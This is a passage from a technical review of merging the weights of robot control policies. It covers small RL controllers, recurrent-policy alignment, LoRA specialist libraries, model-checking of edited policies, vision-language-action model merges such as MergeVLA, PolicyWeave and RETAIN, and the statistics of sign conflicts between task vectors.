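| Separate models | 61.4 | 99.7 |

On the mixed data, the shared start raised the score by about 11 points, and the penalty added a few more. This fits the supervised results on shared training, although the shared start was trained on text about history and geography, which has no obvious connection to walking. It may help just by giving all the networks the same neuron order and useful general-purpose features. On the medium data, the shared start hardly mattered because even merges with random starts scored close to the separate models. Each merged score is an average of only two runs.

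The merged models still scored well below models trained jointly on the mixed data. To close the gap, Lawson and Qureshi replaced ChibiT with GPT-2, whose transformer has 84 million weights, and tried Fisher merging as well as plain averaging. All the merged models in the next table were fine-tuned after merging.

| | Before merging | Plain averaging | Fisher merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChibiT start | 101.9 | 69.8 | 74.4 |
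| GPT-2 start | 101.4 | 92.4 | 95.0 |

With plain averaging, the loss from merging fell from 32 points to 9. The larger network is the most likely reason, but GPT-2 also has more layers than ChibiT and was trained on different text. Its input and output layers are also wider, which leaves more weights to adjust after the merge. About two thirds of the improvement came from HalfCheetah, where the score after merging rose from 39.3 to 84. Lawson and Qureshi report no joint model of GPT-2's size, so the 92.4 can't be fairly compared with joint training.

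Another experiment is closer to ordinary task arithmetic because it has no training after the merge. Its base model was a wider three-layer model trained jointly on medium data from all three robots. A specialist for each robot was fine-tuned from this base on expert data, and the three transformers were then merged.

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.0 | 39.9 | 74.9 | 62.3 |
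| Specialists | 108.3 | 70.5 | 108.8 | 95.9 |
| Plain averaging | 60.2 | 43.7 | 70.4 | 58.1 |
| Fisher merging | 84.3 | 45.5 | 99.0 | 76.3 |

Plain averaging produced a model that did worse than the base model on two of the three robots. Fisher merging improved on the base model for all three but kept only 42% of the specialists' average gain over it, ranging from 18% on HalfCheetah to 71% on Walker2d. The retention ratio is much higher, at 80%, because the base model already scored 65% of what the specialists did. The base model had also needed joint training.

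### Aligning recurrent policies

Wang and colleagues addressed the order of the neurons directly. They trained their policies by imitation learning. Many of the policies were recurrent networks, which keep a hidden state from one step to the next. A robot that sees only part of its surroundings can use this state to remember what it has seen.

Recurrence makes reordering harder. Git Re-Basin can solve an ordinary layer exactly because the permutation P of that layer's neurons acts on only one side of its weight matrix. In a recurrent layer, the same neurons send signals to themselves at the next step, and the recurrent weights change as

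W_rec → P W_rec Pᵀ

Now P appears on both sides, and the shortcut no longer works. FLEET-MERGE, the method of Wang and colleagues, searches for P by gradient descent instead. It does this with soft permutations, matrices of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1. For two neurons, one such matrix is [[0.2, 0.8], [0.8, 0.2]], which leans towards swapping them. The method repeats four steps:

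1. Average all the policies after applying their current permutations.
2. Choose some of the policies and, for each, take a random point on the line between the permuted policy and the average.
3. Measure the imitation loss at that point on the policy's own training data, and adjust its soft permutation to lower the loss.
4. Round each soft permutation to the nearest true one.

Each policy needs only its own data, so the robots don't have to share their recordings. For networks with nonlinear units, it matters that the soft permutations are rounded to hard ones. When Wang and colleagues left them soft, the merged networks did noticeably worse, because blending two neurons doesn't generally preserve the network's function.

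They also argue that rescaling, which reordering can't undo, is rarely a problem in practice. The squared weights of network C, the rescaled copy of A from earlier, add up to just over 32, compared with 4 for A. Training tends to favour small weights, so it is unlikely to end at C. Wang and colleagues prove that among all the reordered and rescaled versions of a recurrent ReLU network with no zero biases, those with the smallest sum of squared weights differ only in neuron order. In their networks, the weight norms generally varied by less than 1% between training runs.

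In tests with pairs of policies trained on the same data, alignment lowered the performance barrier, nearly to zero for some tasks. A harder test used five datasets, each with its own mixture of tasks. FLEET-MERGE did better than plain averaging and Git Re-Basin whether the mixtures were similar or very different. The merged policy was also a better starting point for further training on a small new dataset.

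The best-known result is on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. Wang and colleagues report that one merged policy did about as well on all 50 as a jointly trained policy or separate specialists. However, they merged repeatedly, and the robots resumed training from the merged weights after each merge. This is much easier than merging finished specialists once, because each merge returns all the networks to the same weights before they can drift far apart.

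The right kind of alignment depends on the network. In the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues used imitation learning to train linear controllers with an internal state, on systems with four state variables and 50 sensor readings. Aligning over all invertible matrices worked better than reordering, and both beat plain averaging.

They also constructed systems in which the stabilising controllers fall into two disconnected sets, so not even a curved path of stabilising controllers joins the two sets. Reordering wasn't enough to merge controllers from different sets, but applying a general invertible matrix was.

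### Averaging during online RL

Repeated merging with plain averages is also called federated averaging. Engineers use it to train one model on data that must stay on separate devices. It also applies to on-policy RL. If several agents start from the same weights and each takes one policy-gradient step in its own environment, averaging their weights is the same as one step of joint training on the average reward, as it was with adding one-step task vectors. The step is still on-policy because every agent acted with the shared weights. If the agents take many steps before averaging, their policies diverge and the match is only approximate. Longer intervals between averages make the procedure less like joint training and more like merging finished specialists.

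Wang and colleagues tried this in a small experiment with the on-policy algorithm REINFORCE. Five agents learned CartPole, a simple simulated task in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Each agent had its own copy of the environment and random seed. The agents averaged their weights, without any alignment, at intervals from 10 to 1,000 episodes. They learned about equally well across this range, and the merged policy performed better than the individual policies did on average.

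This is direct evidence that averaging can work with online RL, but the test was easy. All five agents had the same task, so they had no different skills that could interfere with each other. The merged policy also benefits from five agents' experience, which could explain why it beat the individual policies. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

Federated averaging also keeps the main burden of joint on-policy training, because all the environments still have to run throughout. It reduces communication, since the agents periodically exchange weights instead of sending all their data. For a fleet of robots that record video all day, this reduction can matter more than the burden of running the environments.

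### Storing specialists as adapters

Small controllers may not need merging if the specialists take up little space. In *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues (2026) used online RL to train a library of specialists for Meta-World. Using PPO for both stages, they trained a base policy to pick up a small cylinder and move it to a new place, then fine-tuned it separately for each of six other tasks, either changing all the weights or training only LoRA adapters. The policy and its critic each had three hidden layers of 400 units, and full fine-tuning trained 675,609 parameters across the two networks.

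Lyngset and colleagues repeated every combination of task and method 100 times, for a total of 3,600 runs. A run succeeded if the policy completed at least 98% of its evaluation attempts within 2 million training steps. Adapters of rank 1, which multiply a single column by a single row, succeeded consistently on four of the tasks, including opening a drawer and hammering, with only 4,082 trainable parameters. Playing basketball and unplugging a peg needed a rank of about 2 to 8. With a high enough rank, the adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning, and they failed less often on the drawer task.

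The choice of base policy mattered more. LoRA worked poorly when the base policy had not learned to use the gripper, which nearly all the tasks require. On the drawer task, training with PPO was difficult from random weights but went well from the pick-and-place base. Training on a related task can therefore give a small controller some of the benefits that pretraining gives a language model.

An adapter of rank 8 takes about 135 kilobytes. A library of ten specialists takes 4.1 megabytes with adapters, compared with 27.1 megabytes as ten full networks. Merging the ten into one network would reduce the 4.1 megabytes only to 2.7, the size of the base policy. Storage is therefore a weak reason to merge controllers of this size. Merging would still help if the robot had no reliable way to tell which specialist to use, or if a task required several skills at once.

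Lyngset and colleagues propose that a supervisor should choose one specialist at a time, so that the specialists' adapters never interfere with each other. They did not add any adapters together, but their specialists would suit a merging experiment. All of them come from one base policy and one robot arm. Judging by the numbers of trainable weights, they also seem to share a frozen output layer, which would prevent mismatches there. But training normalised the observations, and the specialists would have to use the same normalisation before anyone could safely add their weight changes.

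The success of low ranks means that a low-rank change is enough to learn these tasks, but ordinary RL may still make higher-rank changes to a controller.

### Checking a controller after changing its weights

Changing a controller's weights, whether by merging or by hand, can break it, and simulated runs can miss rare failures. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) instead computes the probability of success. Its experiments involve neither RL training nor merging. A language model writes all the weights of a small policy network as numbers in its answer, and the model checker Storm then checks the network.

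Writing weights directly is possible because ReLU neurons can express exact rules. If f is a whole number, such as the units of fuel left in a tank, then

relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

is 1 when f is at least c and 0 otherwise. Further neurons can combine several such tests into a rule for choosing an action. Averaging two networks that contain this test in the same position, one with c = 3 and the other with c = 5, gives a test with c = 4. This might be a sensible compromise, or it might leave a vehicle stranded one unit short of the petrol station.

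To check a policy, Storm needs a complete model of the environment, with a finite number of states. It follows the policy's action in every state the policy can reach and builds a chain of all possible outcomes with their probabilities. From this chain it computes how likely the policy is to meet a stated requirement. In one environment, a taxi must complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while its fuel is below 4 units.

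In one run, the first network that the language model wrote met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The model then edited the weights to make the network's actions agree with a table of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After receiving Storm's result, the model edited the weights again and restored the probability to 1.

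The two measures can differ this much because they cover different states. The table includes many states that the taxi never reaches, where a wrong action does no harm, but a single wrong action on the taxi's usual route can ruin every trip. A merged controller's average error on recorded actions could mislead in the same way, as the unstable average of two good linear controllers showed.

A successful check also covers only the requirement that Storm tested. Gross took six networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them, unchanged, on three jobs. Four still succeeded with probability 1, and the other two succeeded with probability 0. A merged controller therefore needs a separate check for each specialist's task and for any safety requirement that none of the specialists was trained on.

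The method would be hard to apply to the walking robots in most merging experiments. Gross's largest environment had 16,496 states, and the largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, and dividing each of 20 sensor readings into ten ranges would give 10^20 states.

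## Merging large robot policies

The largest controller that Lawson and Qureshi merged had a transformer with 84 million weights. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies with hundreds of millions to several billion weights. Unlike most small controllers, they start from a pretrained network and receive a written instruction specifying the task. Simple merges of VLAs have often failed completely, even though both of these features should make merging easier.

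### How a VLA is built

A VLA begins as a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and writes text. Its vision encoder turns camera images into vectors, and its language model processes these together with an instruction such as "open the drawer". Developers then fine-tune the VLM on robot demonstrations, which people often record by steering the robot remotely. This is imitation learning. If the demonstrator took action a_t in situation s_t during task T, training minimises the average of

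−log π(a_t | s_t, T)

which makes the recorded actions more likely.

VLAs produce actions in two main ways. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights, writes actions as rarely used vocabulary tokens. π0 adds an action expert, a smaller network that reads the internal activations of the VLM inside the VLA (called the backbone) and outputs a short sequence of continuous actions. The action expert uses flow matching, which turns random noise into actions over several steps.

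Some developers then continue training with RL. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) merges VLAs both before and after an RL stage. *MergeVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) study only VLAs trained by imitation.

### Why simple merges fail

For each of two base models, Fu and colleagues merged four specialists, one per suite of LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with ten tasks per suite and 50 demonstrations per task. The OpenVLA specialists averaged 76.5% success on their own suites, and the specialists built on VLA-Adapter, a much smaller VLA with an action expert, averaged 98.5%. Merging either set with task arithmetic produced a model that scored 0% on every suite. The specialists also scored 0% on suites they had not trained on,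 so the merged model could get each skill from only one task vector.

To locate the problem in OpenVLA, they merged one part at a time and left the other parts as each specialist had them. They used Iso-CTS, a close relative of the Iso-C rule. These are the average success rates:

| Part merged | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.5 |
| Vision encoder | 47.4 |
| Vision encoder and the projector that links it to the language model | 44.2 |
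| Language model without its output layer | 0.0 |
| Output layer | 73.6 |

Merging the language model clearly does the most damage, although merging the vision encoder also does a lot. The output layers are nearly interchangeable. When the Spatial specialist used the Object specialist's output layer, it still succeeded in 82% of 20 attempts.

The damage also grew as Fu and colleagues merged more of the language model's 32 blocks, starting from the input side. Success on the Spatial suite was still about 80% with the first 8 blocks merged, but zero with more than 21. They conclude that conflicts are worse in deeper blocks, but the test can't separate depth from the number of merged blocks because both increase together. Merging only the last 8 blocks would have separated the two effects.

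They suspect that robot control needs more precise outputs than language does because small errors compound, as they also do in small controllers. OpenVLA evidently had this problem even though it outputs actions as tokens, like a language model.

In VLA-Adapter, the action expert causes a second problem. Even after Fu and colleagues reduced interference in the backbone, averaging the action experts gave a 0% success rate. The specialists' action experts differed moderately in the early blocks and sharply in the last ones. Fu and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which lets the action expert's activations influence each other and may spread task-specific changes from block to block.

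A simpler possible explanation is that the action experts, which train from scratch, may have started from different random weights, which would leave their neurons in different orders. The paper describes identical initialisation in one place and no shared initialisation in another. A shared random start would fit better with its later finding that averaging works for most blocks of a redesigned action expert.

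### Masks and a redesigned action expert

MergeVLA, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, first merges the backbones' LoRA changes with an ordinary rule such as task arithmetic or TIES. It then gives each task a mask that switches off part of the merged change. For task t, the mask keeps weight i if

|τ_t,i| > c · |τ_merged,i − τ_t,i|

where c sets how strict the mask is. With plain addition, the difference on the right is the sum of the other specialists' changes. A weight therefore stays active if the task's own change is large compared with everyone else's. The masked weights return to their base values.

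In the four-weight example, the two task vectors add up to (0.5, −0.6, 0.05, 0.6). With c = 0.6, the value used in the paper, A's mask keeps the first and third entries and B's keeps the second and fourth. The robot then uses (0.5, 0, 0.05, 0) for task A and (0, −0.6, 0, 0.6) for task B, so the tasks share none of the changes.

The LIBERO specialists came close to this extreme. With four tasks merged, more than 75% of the weights passed exactly one mask. Some of this would happen by chance. For two unrelated task vectors with Gaussian entries of equal size, about 69% of weights would pass exactly one mask at c = 0.6. But with four such vectors, a weight would pass about two masks on average, so the measured figure is higher than expected by chance.

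MergeVLA also changes the action expert before training. It removes the self-attention layers and keeps the cross-attention layers, which read from the backbone. It also restricts the gate that scales the backbone's signal to values between 0 and 1, because the original range of −1 to 1 allowed the gate to suppress or reverse the signal. After training, the method averages the action expert's blocks across tasks, except for the last block, which stays separate for each task.

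The table gives success rates in percent on the four LIBERO suites. The Long suite contains the tasks with the most steps. Every merge uses task arithmetic with masks, except the last, which uses TIES with masks.

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MergeVLA specialists | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| OpenVLA, all merged | 74.2 | 82.6 | 68.8 | 24.0 | 62.4 |
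| VLA-Adapter, all merged | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VLA-Adapter, separate last blocks | 50.2 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 23.1 |
| MergeVLA, separate last blocks | 98.0 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 89.7 |
| MergeVLA with TIES, separate last blocks | 94.8 | 94.6 | 91.8 | 79.4 | 90.2 |

The redesign accounts for most of the improvement over VLA-Adapter, since it raised the average from 23.1% to 89.7% with the same merging rule, masks and separate last blocks. It lowered the individual specialists' scores by only 1.8 points. The merged model still lost 15.6 to 18.4 points on Long, where errors have more time to accumulate.

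Fu and colleagues also tested the same models on LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as lighting, camera position and instruction wording. The MergeVLA specialists averaged 72.4% and the TIES merge 62.5%. The merge did better than separate VLA-Adapter specialists, which averaged 59.0%, but this advantage comes from the new architecture.

Merging across robots required more separate network blocks. On RoboTwin, a simulator with two-armed robots, three specialists trained to do the same task on different robots averaged 88.0%. Their merge scored 88.7% when each kept its own last two blocks. When the three robots had different tasks, the specialists averaged 76.0%. With two separate blocks, the merge scored 0% at passing an object from one arm to the other, compared with the specialist's 46%. With three separate blocks, it scored 38% on this task and 70.7% overall.

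On a real SO-101 arm that had to pick, push and stack cubes, the TIES merge succeeded in 54 of 60 attempts, the same as the specialists, while task arithmetic succeeded in 40. Sixty attempts are too few to rule out a moderate loss from TIES, but they show that a merged VLA can work outside a simulator.

### A shared action interface

Zhang, Fu and colleagues found another cause of failure in what they call the action interface. This interface consists of the statistics that normalise actions, the encoder that turns actions into the network's internal representation, and the decoder that turns that back into actions. If fine-tuning changes the interface, the hidden layers can adjust to compensate. Merging then combines interfaces and hidden layers that no longer match.

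They illustrate this with a specialist t that outputs d_t h_t z for input z, where h_t stands for its hidden layers and d_t for its interface. For K specialists with average coefficients d̄ and h̄,

merged action − average of the specialists' actions = −(1/K) Σ_t (d_t − d̄)(h_t − h̄)z

When d and h vary together, the merged action can be wrong even if all the specialists agree, as with network A and its rescaled copy C. If all the specialists share d, the merged network outputs the average of their actions, which may still be a bad action when the tasks differ.

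The proposed remedy is to freeze the base model's interface and backbone in all the specialists and train only LoRA adapters in the hidden layers of the action model. Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested this on GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, using imitation learning on 18 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, a simulator in which a robot moves around and handles objects. The merged policies' success rate, averaged over four merging rules, rose from 17.0% with separate interfaces to 52.8% with a shared one. The specialists did about equally well either way, at 64.1% and 65.6%.

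Further tests changed one part of the interface at a time in otherwise unmerged specialists. Replacing each specialist's decoder with the average of all the decoders lowered success only from 64.1% to 60.4%. Averaging the encoders lowered it to 17.1%, and using the base model's normalisation lowered it to 12.3%. The normalisations differed most for the movement of the robot's base. In one run of a task that required moving an object to the stove, the robot drifted 54.1 cm by step 160 under the average of specialists with separate interfaces, but moved no more than 0.1 cm with a shared interface.

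This remedy works less well for long tasks. On LIBERO-10, the ten tasks in the Long suite, the four rules scored 0% with separate interfaces and between 14.0 and 28.2% with a shared one. Specialists trained for the individual tasks averaged 80.8%. The merged policies met 53.9 to 61.2% of each task's goals on average, so they often completed parts of a task but rarely all of it.

### Merging VLAs after RL

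For the kitchen tasks, Zhang, Fu and colleagues also trained every specialist further with PPO, an on-policy RL algorithm. RL updated the same LoRA adapters that imitation had trained, so the final task vectors contain the changes from both stages. For comparison, they applied joint RL to a model trained jointly by imitation on all 18 tasks. Joint RL ran for 600 steps, close to the specialists' combined total of 610.

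The table gives average success rates in percent. SSR-Merge is a rule designed for LoRA adapters. PolicyWeave is the paper's own method, which selects specialists for each task.

| | Imitation only | Imitation, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 65.6 | 76.2 |
| Joint training | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Plain averaging | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| TIES | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| Iso-CTS | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| TSV-Merge | 54.7 | 61.4 |
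| SSR-Merge | 58.9 | 62.8 |
| PolicyWeave | 64.7 | 74.1 |

All five ordinary merges improved after RL, but none kept more than about two thirds of the specialists' 10.6-point gain, and TIES kept only 1.3 points. On average, the five merges had 82% of the specialists' success rate before RL and 75% after. RL therefore didn't make these specialists easier to merge, whereas it did for the language models that Ren and colleagues trained. The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between RL and imitation, because the specialists in the second column had also trained for longer.

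TSV-Merge and SSR-Merge scored slightly higher than joint RL, which suggests that merging RL-trained VLAs can compete with joint training. Each average covers 900 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 2.3 points, so a lead of 2.1 points could easily be chance. The joint baseline may also have been weak. It gained only 2.6 points from RL, and it started from a checkpoint trained by the benchmark's developers, while each specialist used the RL checkpoint that did best on its own validation attempts.

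Some of the merges' success may also come from the base model. Plain averaging adds only one eighteenth of each specialist's change, yet it succeeded about half the time. GR00T had already trained on other RoboCasa365 data and may have been able to do some of the tasks before fine-tuning. Ordinary merging did badly where a skill depended more on RL. RL raised the success rate of the specialist for moving to a place in the kitchen from 22 to 68%, but the ordinary merges of the RL specialists scored only 6 to 22% on this task. For turning on the kettle, by contrast, four of the five merges matched or beat the specialist's 90%, with two reaching 96 and 98%.

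### Choosing specialists at run time

PolicyWeave uses the first camera images and the instruction to choose which specialists to merge. It works in four steps:

1. Run the base model once and record the inputs to eight attention layers that connect the action model with the backbone.
2. In each layer, score every specialist by how strongly its LoRA change responds to these inputs. For change ΔW and inputs H, the score is ‖ΔWH‖² / (‖ΔW‖²‖H‖²), so a longer task vector has no advantage.
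3. Add up each specialist's scores, then remove one layer at a time and check whether the same specialist still comes first. If it always does, use it alone. Otherwise, take as many specialists from the top of the original ranking as needed to include every specialist that came first in a check.
4. Average the chosen specialists' changes in proportion to their total scores, and keep the result fixed for the whole attempt.

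Suppose specialist A scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 in three layers, and B scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. A has the higher total, 0.9 to 0.7. Without the first layer, B has the higher total, 0.6 to 0.4, so the method merges both and gives A a weight of 0.9/1.6, or about 56%.

The method rarely merges anything. On LIBERO-10, where all the specialists learned by imitation, it chose an average of 1.076 specialists per attempt over 500 attempts. The reported success rates imply that it merged specialists in only 33 attempts and ran a single unmodified specialist in the other 467. Always using the top-ranked specialist gave 73.2% success, compared with 75.4% for the full method and 66.2% for always merging the top two.

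The rare merges seemed to help. In those 33 attempts, the merged policy succeeded 21 times and the top-ranked specialist 12 times. The top-ranked specialist was the correct one in 93.6% of all attempts, so merging probably protects against picking the wrong specialist when the choice is uncertain. A shared interface matters here too, since every attempt that used a merge with separate interfaces failed.

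PolicyWeave's 74.1% after RL therefore probably reflects choosing the right specialist more than adding weights, at least if it chose as few specialists for the kitchen tasks as it did on LIBERO-10. The five ordinary merges are better evidence about merging itself. On a real Piper arm with four tasks, PolicyWeave succeeded in 67.5% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a jointly trained GR00T. PolicyWeave ranked the right specialist first every time, so this result also gives little evidence that weight changes from different tasks can work together.

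MergeVLA depends on selection in a different way. It runs the backbone with every task's mask on the first observation and compares the resulting activations with the main directions of the action expert's value matrices, which determine what attention passes on. It uses the mask and last block of the best-matching task until the attempt ends. When Fu and colleagues instead used the key matrices, which determine how much attention each position receives, the method often picked the wrong task, and success on the Object suite fell from 98.8% to zero.

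With MergeVLA, the robot thus runs a different network for each suite, and no network has to perform another suite's tasks. The masks avoid interference in the backbone by turning off most of the conflicting changes. When Fu and colleagues lowered c to 0.2, which left more of the merged change active, the model failed completely on Long. In the action expert, however, all the tasks share the same averaged weights in every block except the last, which is merging in the ordinary sense.

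MergeVLA still saves memory. The merged model has 0.70 billion weights, compared with 2.72 billion for four separate specialists, though it also has to store the masks. It is more like a compressed library of specialists than one network that has learned four skills. A developer who doesn't need compression could skip merging altogether. For example, according to Zhang, Fu and colleagues, the CORAL system trains a separate LoRA adapter for each task and loads one at a time.

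### Blending a generalist with its fine-tuned version

Merging can also help a VLA learn one new task without forgetting what it knew. VLAs trained on many tasks often need fine-tuning for a new one, but with fewer than about 100 demonstrations they tend to overfit. They get better at the task in the room where someone recorded the demonstrations, and worse with other objects, camera angles and tasks. RETAIN, the method of Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, interpolates between the weights before and after fine-tuning:

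θ_merged = (1 − α)θ_base + αθ_fine-tuned = θ_base + ατ

This is task arithmetic with a single task vector, so there is no interference from other specialists. The method uses one network and needs no selection at run time.

The real-world tests used a Franka arm and a VLA from the π0 family trained on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it by imitation to wipe a whiteboard, with roughly 50 demonstrations, or to put plates in a drying rack, with roughly 100. They chose α from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 using one changed scene, then tested that value on two others.

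Ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded in about 70 to 80% of attempts in familiar conditions but averaged 30 to 50% in the new scenes. RETAIN scored over 60% on the plates task and nearly 80% on the whiteboard task there. It also did about as well as the original VLA on 44 other tasks. Mixing some of the original training data into the fine-tuning data before merging usually improved the results further.

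The benefit of merging depends on the base model's pretraining. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues repeated the plates experiment with base models trained on 20,000 episodes from DROID, on all 76,000, and on DROID plus a larger private collection. More pretraining data made merging help more in new scenes but hardly changed its effect in familiar ones. In LIBERO, where the base model was trained on only 5,300 episodes, the gains over other methods were smaller. Values of α near zero gave almost no success there, because the merged policy had learned too little of the new task.

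RETAIN also tested separate values of α for the vision encoder, the language model and the action expert on one LIBERO task. The language model's value mattered most and worked best at 0.8, while the other two parts worked best fully fine-tuned. On three LIBERO tasks, interpolating only the language model did about as well as interpolating everything. Merging the language model caused complete failure in the OpenVLA results, but that merge combined changes from four specialists, while RETAIN only shrinks one change. In both cases, the language model had the largest effect on the outcome.

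RETAIN can also add tasks one after another. The second round of fine-tuning starts from the merged model, so with the same α each time, the result is

θ_base + ατ_1 + ατ_2

This resembles a merge of two specialists, but the second task vector comes from training a network that already contains the first, so training can adjust the second change to work alongside the first. On the real robot, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues added the plates task and then the whiteboard task. The final policy did better on both tasks, in familiar and new scenes, than a policy fine-tuned in sequence on a mixture of old and new data. The network gains two skills without masks or a selector, but the developer has to train on the tasks one after the other, so this method can't combine specialists that already exist.

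### Restoring a VLA's language ability

Fine-tuning on robot data also damages a VLM's ability to describe images and answer questions. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tried to restore this ability by merging a VLA with the VLM it came from. Only one of the two models controls a robot, so the experiment tests whether control survives a merge, not whether two control skills can coexist. The VLM was PaliGemma, with 3 billion weights, and the VLAs were π0-FAST and π0.5. All training on robot data used imitation learning.

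Simple interpolation between PaliGemma, a VLM, and π0-FAST, the VLA trained from it, failed. π0-FAST succeeded in 70 to 88% of attempts on three LIBERO suites. Scaling its task vector, the change in weights from PaliGemma, to 90% reduced success to 5 to 17%, and scaling it to 70% reduced success to zero. This destroyed control much faster than RETAIN's interpolation did, probably because RETAIN's base model could already control a robot, while PaliGemma had to learn from scratch how to produce actions.

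Aissi and colleagues instead decomposed each layer's task vector into its singular-value components and gave every component a separate coefficient:

W_merged = W_VLM + Σ_k α_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Here σ_k is the component's singular value, v_k its input direction and u_k its output direction. A coefficient of 1 keeps the component and 0 removes it. The method trains about 380,000 coefficients on LIBERO images, using captions written by the VLM and actions predicted by the VLA. The loss rewards good captions and accurate actions and penalises drift from either model's outputs. Both models' weights stay frozen.

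The table gives accuracy on VQAv2 (questions about images) and success rates on the three LIBERO suites, all in percent. "One coefficient per layer" is AdaMerging, an older method trained here with the same loss.

| | VQAv2 | Spatial | Goal | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| π0.5 merged, one coefficient per layer | 38.2 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
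| π0.5 merged, one per component | 48.7 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| π0-FAST merged, one per component | 28.9 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 79.8 |

The merged π0.5 model recovered most of its language ability and kept nearly all of its control. The merged π0-FAST model recovered less language ability and lost 8 to 9 points on each suite, perhaps because it produces words and actions through the same output layer. The control tests used the same simulated benchmark as the training data, so the results may not carry over to other robots or scenes.

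Control depended on many components. When Aissi and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest components in each layer, the robot never succeeded. With 256, average success was 64%, and it took 1,024 to exceed 90%. Captions were already good with 16, but this doesn't show that language ability depends on only a few dominant components, as they conclude, because removing a component brings the layer closer to the original VLM, which already writes good captions. The control result is more informative because it suggests that rules that keep only the strongest directions of a task vector could destroy a VLA's skill if its base model is a plain VLM. Spectral rewiring was able to keep far fewer directions, but it was applied to RL updates to language models that could already do much of the task.

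### Merging perception and navigation skills

Some specialist models for robots do not control motors. *UNITE* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for locating objects, spatial reasoning, navigation and understanding driving scenes. Only navigation involves choosing what to do next. In the navigation test, R2R, the model must follow written directions through buildings it has not seen.

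Ordinary merging worked far better here than it did for VLAs. On 22 tests of perception and reasoning, the strongest merging methods kept 98.6 to 98.9% of the best specialist's score on average. TIES, however, did badly on most tests. In navigation, the best merge succeeded in 55.2% of attempts, compared with 57.5% for the navigation specialist. But the spatial-reasoning specialist also reached 56.8%, so the merge didn't have to preserve a skill that only one specialist had.

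UNITE keeps more of each specialist than an ordinary merge does. It stores every specialist's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and hold more than half of the weights, and averages the rest of the network. A small router chooses which specialist's block to use for each token. To save space, UNITE approximates specialist e's weight matrix as

W_e ≈ C + diag(a_e) S_e

where all specialists share C, S_e contains only +1 and −1, and a_e gives one scale per row. If a row is (0.5, 0.1) in one specialist and (0.1, 0.5) in another, then C = (0.3, 0.3), a scale of 0.2 and opposite signs reproduce both exactly. For real matrices, the method alternates between choosing the best signs and scales for the current C and choosing the best C for those signs and scales. This lowered the error by 20 to 22% compared with fixing C at the average.

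The complete model takes 20.3 gigabytes, compared with 17.5 for one specialist and 70.1 for all four. It succeeded in 59.6% of navigation attempts, more than any specialist. The gain came from training the router on data that included R2R examples, since the compressed model scored 57.0% before this training. On the 22 other tests, UNITE kept 98.8% of the best specialist's score, no better than the strongest ordinary merges. It did worse on VSI-Bench, a video test, where compression lowered the score from 62.4 to 47.4. Like MergeVLA, UNITE avoids some conflicts by keeping parts of the specialists separate, but it can switch between them at every token, while MergeVLA chooses once per attempt.

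## How interference and sign conflicts change with model size and number of models

OpenVLA has 7 billion weights, about as many as some language models that merge well, yet when Fu and colleagues merged its specialists, the merged model lost every skill. Size alone doesn't protect a merge, then, although most researchers who have varied it think it helps. But they have measured different things: the performance lost in merging, the cosine between task vectors, and the share of weights with a sign conflict. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Nearly all the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning of language models.

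### What chance alone produces

Take two unrelated task vectors with d entries each. Their cosine is the sum of d products divided by the product of the two lengths. The products are negative as often as positive, so they mostly cancel and their sum grows only like √d, while the product of the lengths grows like d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

√d / d = 1/√d

The cosine expected by chance is 0.0013 for 596,000 weights, the size of the small transformers that Lawson and Qureshi merged, and 0.00001 for 8 billion. A cosine of 0.01 would be about 8 times the chance level in the small network and 900 times in the large one. If cosines shrink as models grow, the reason may just be that the chance level falls. The formula assumes independent entries, but the entries of LoRA updates aren't independent, so chance cosines between them can be larger.

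For signs, suppose that paired entries of the two vectors follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and correlation c. Then

P(same sign) = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

If each pair of entries is treated as the projections of a randomly oriented vector onto two directions separated by an angle φ, with cos φ = c, the entries have opposite signs with probability φ/π. The signs therefore agree 53% of the time at c = 0.10, and only 67% even at c = 0.5. The formula fits McClendon's RL-trained agents well. It predicts 51.9 to 53.2% agreement for their cosines of 0.06 to 0.10, and the measured rate was 51.9%.

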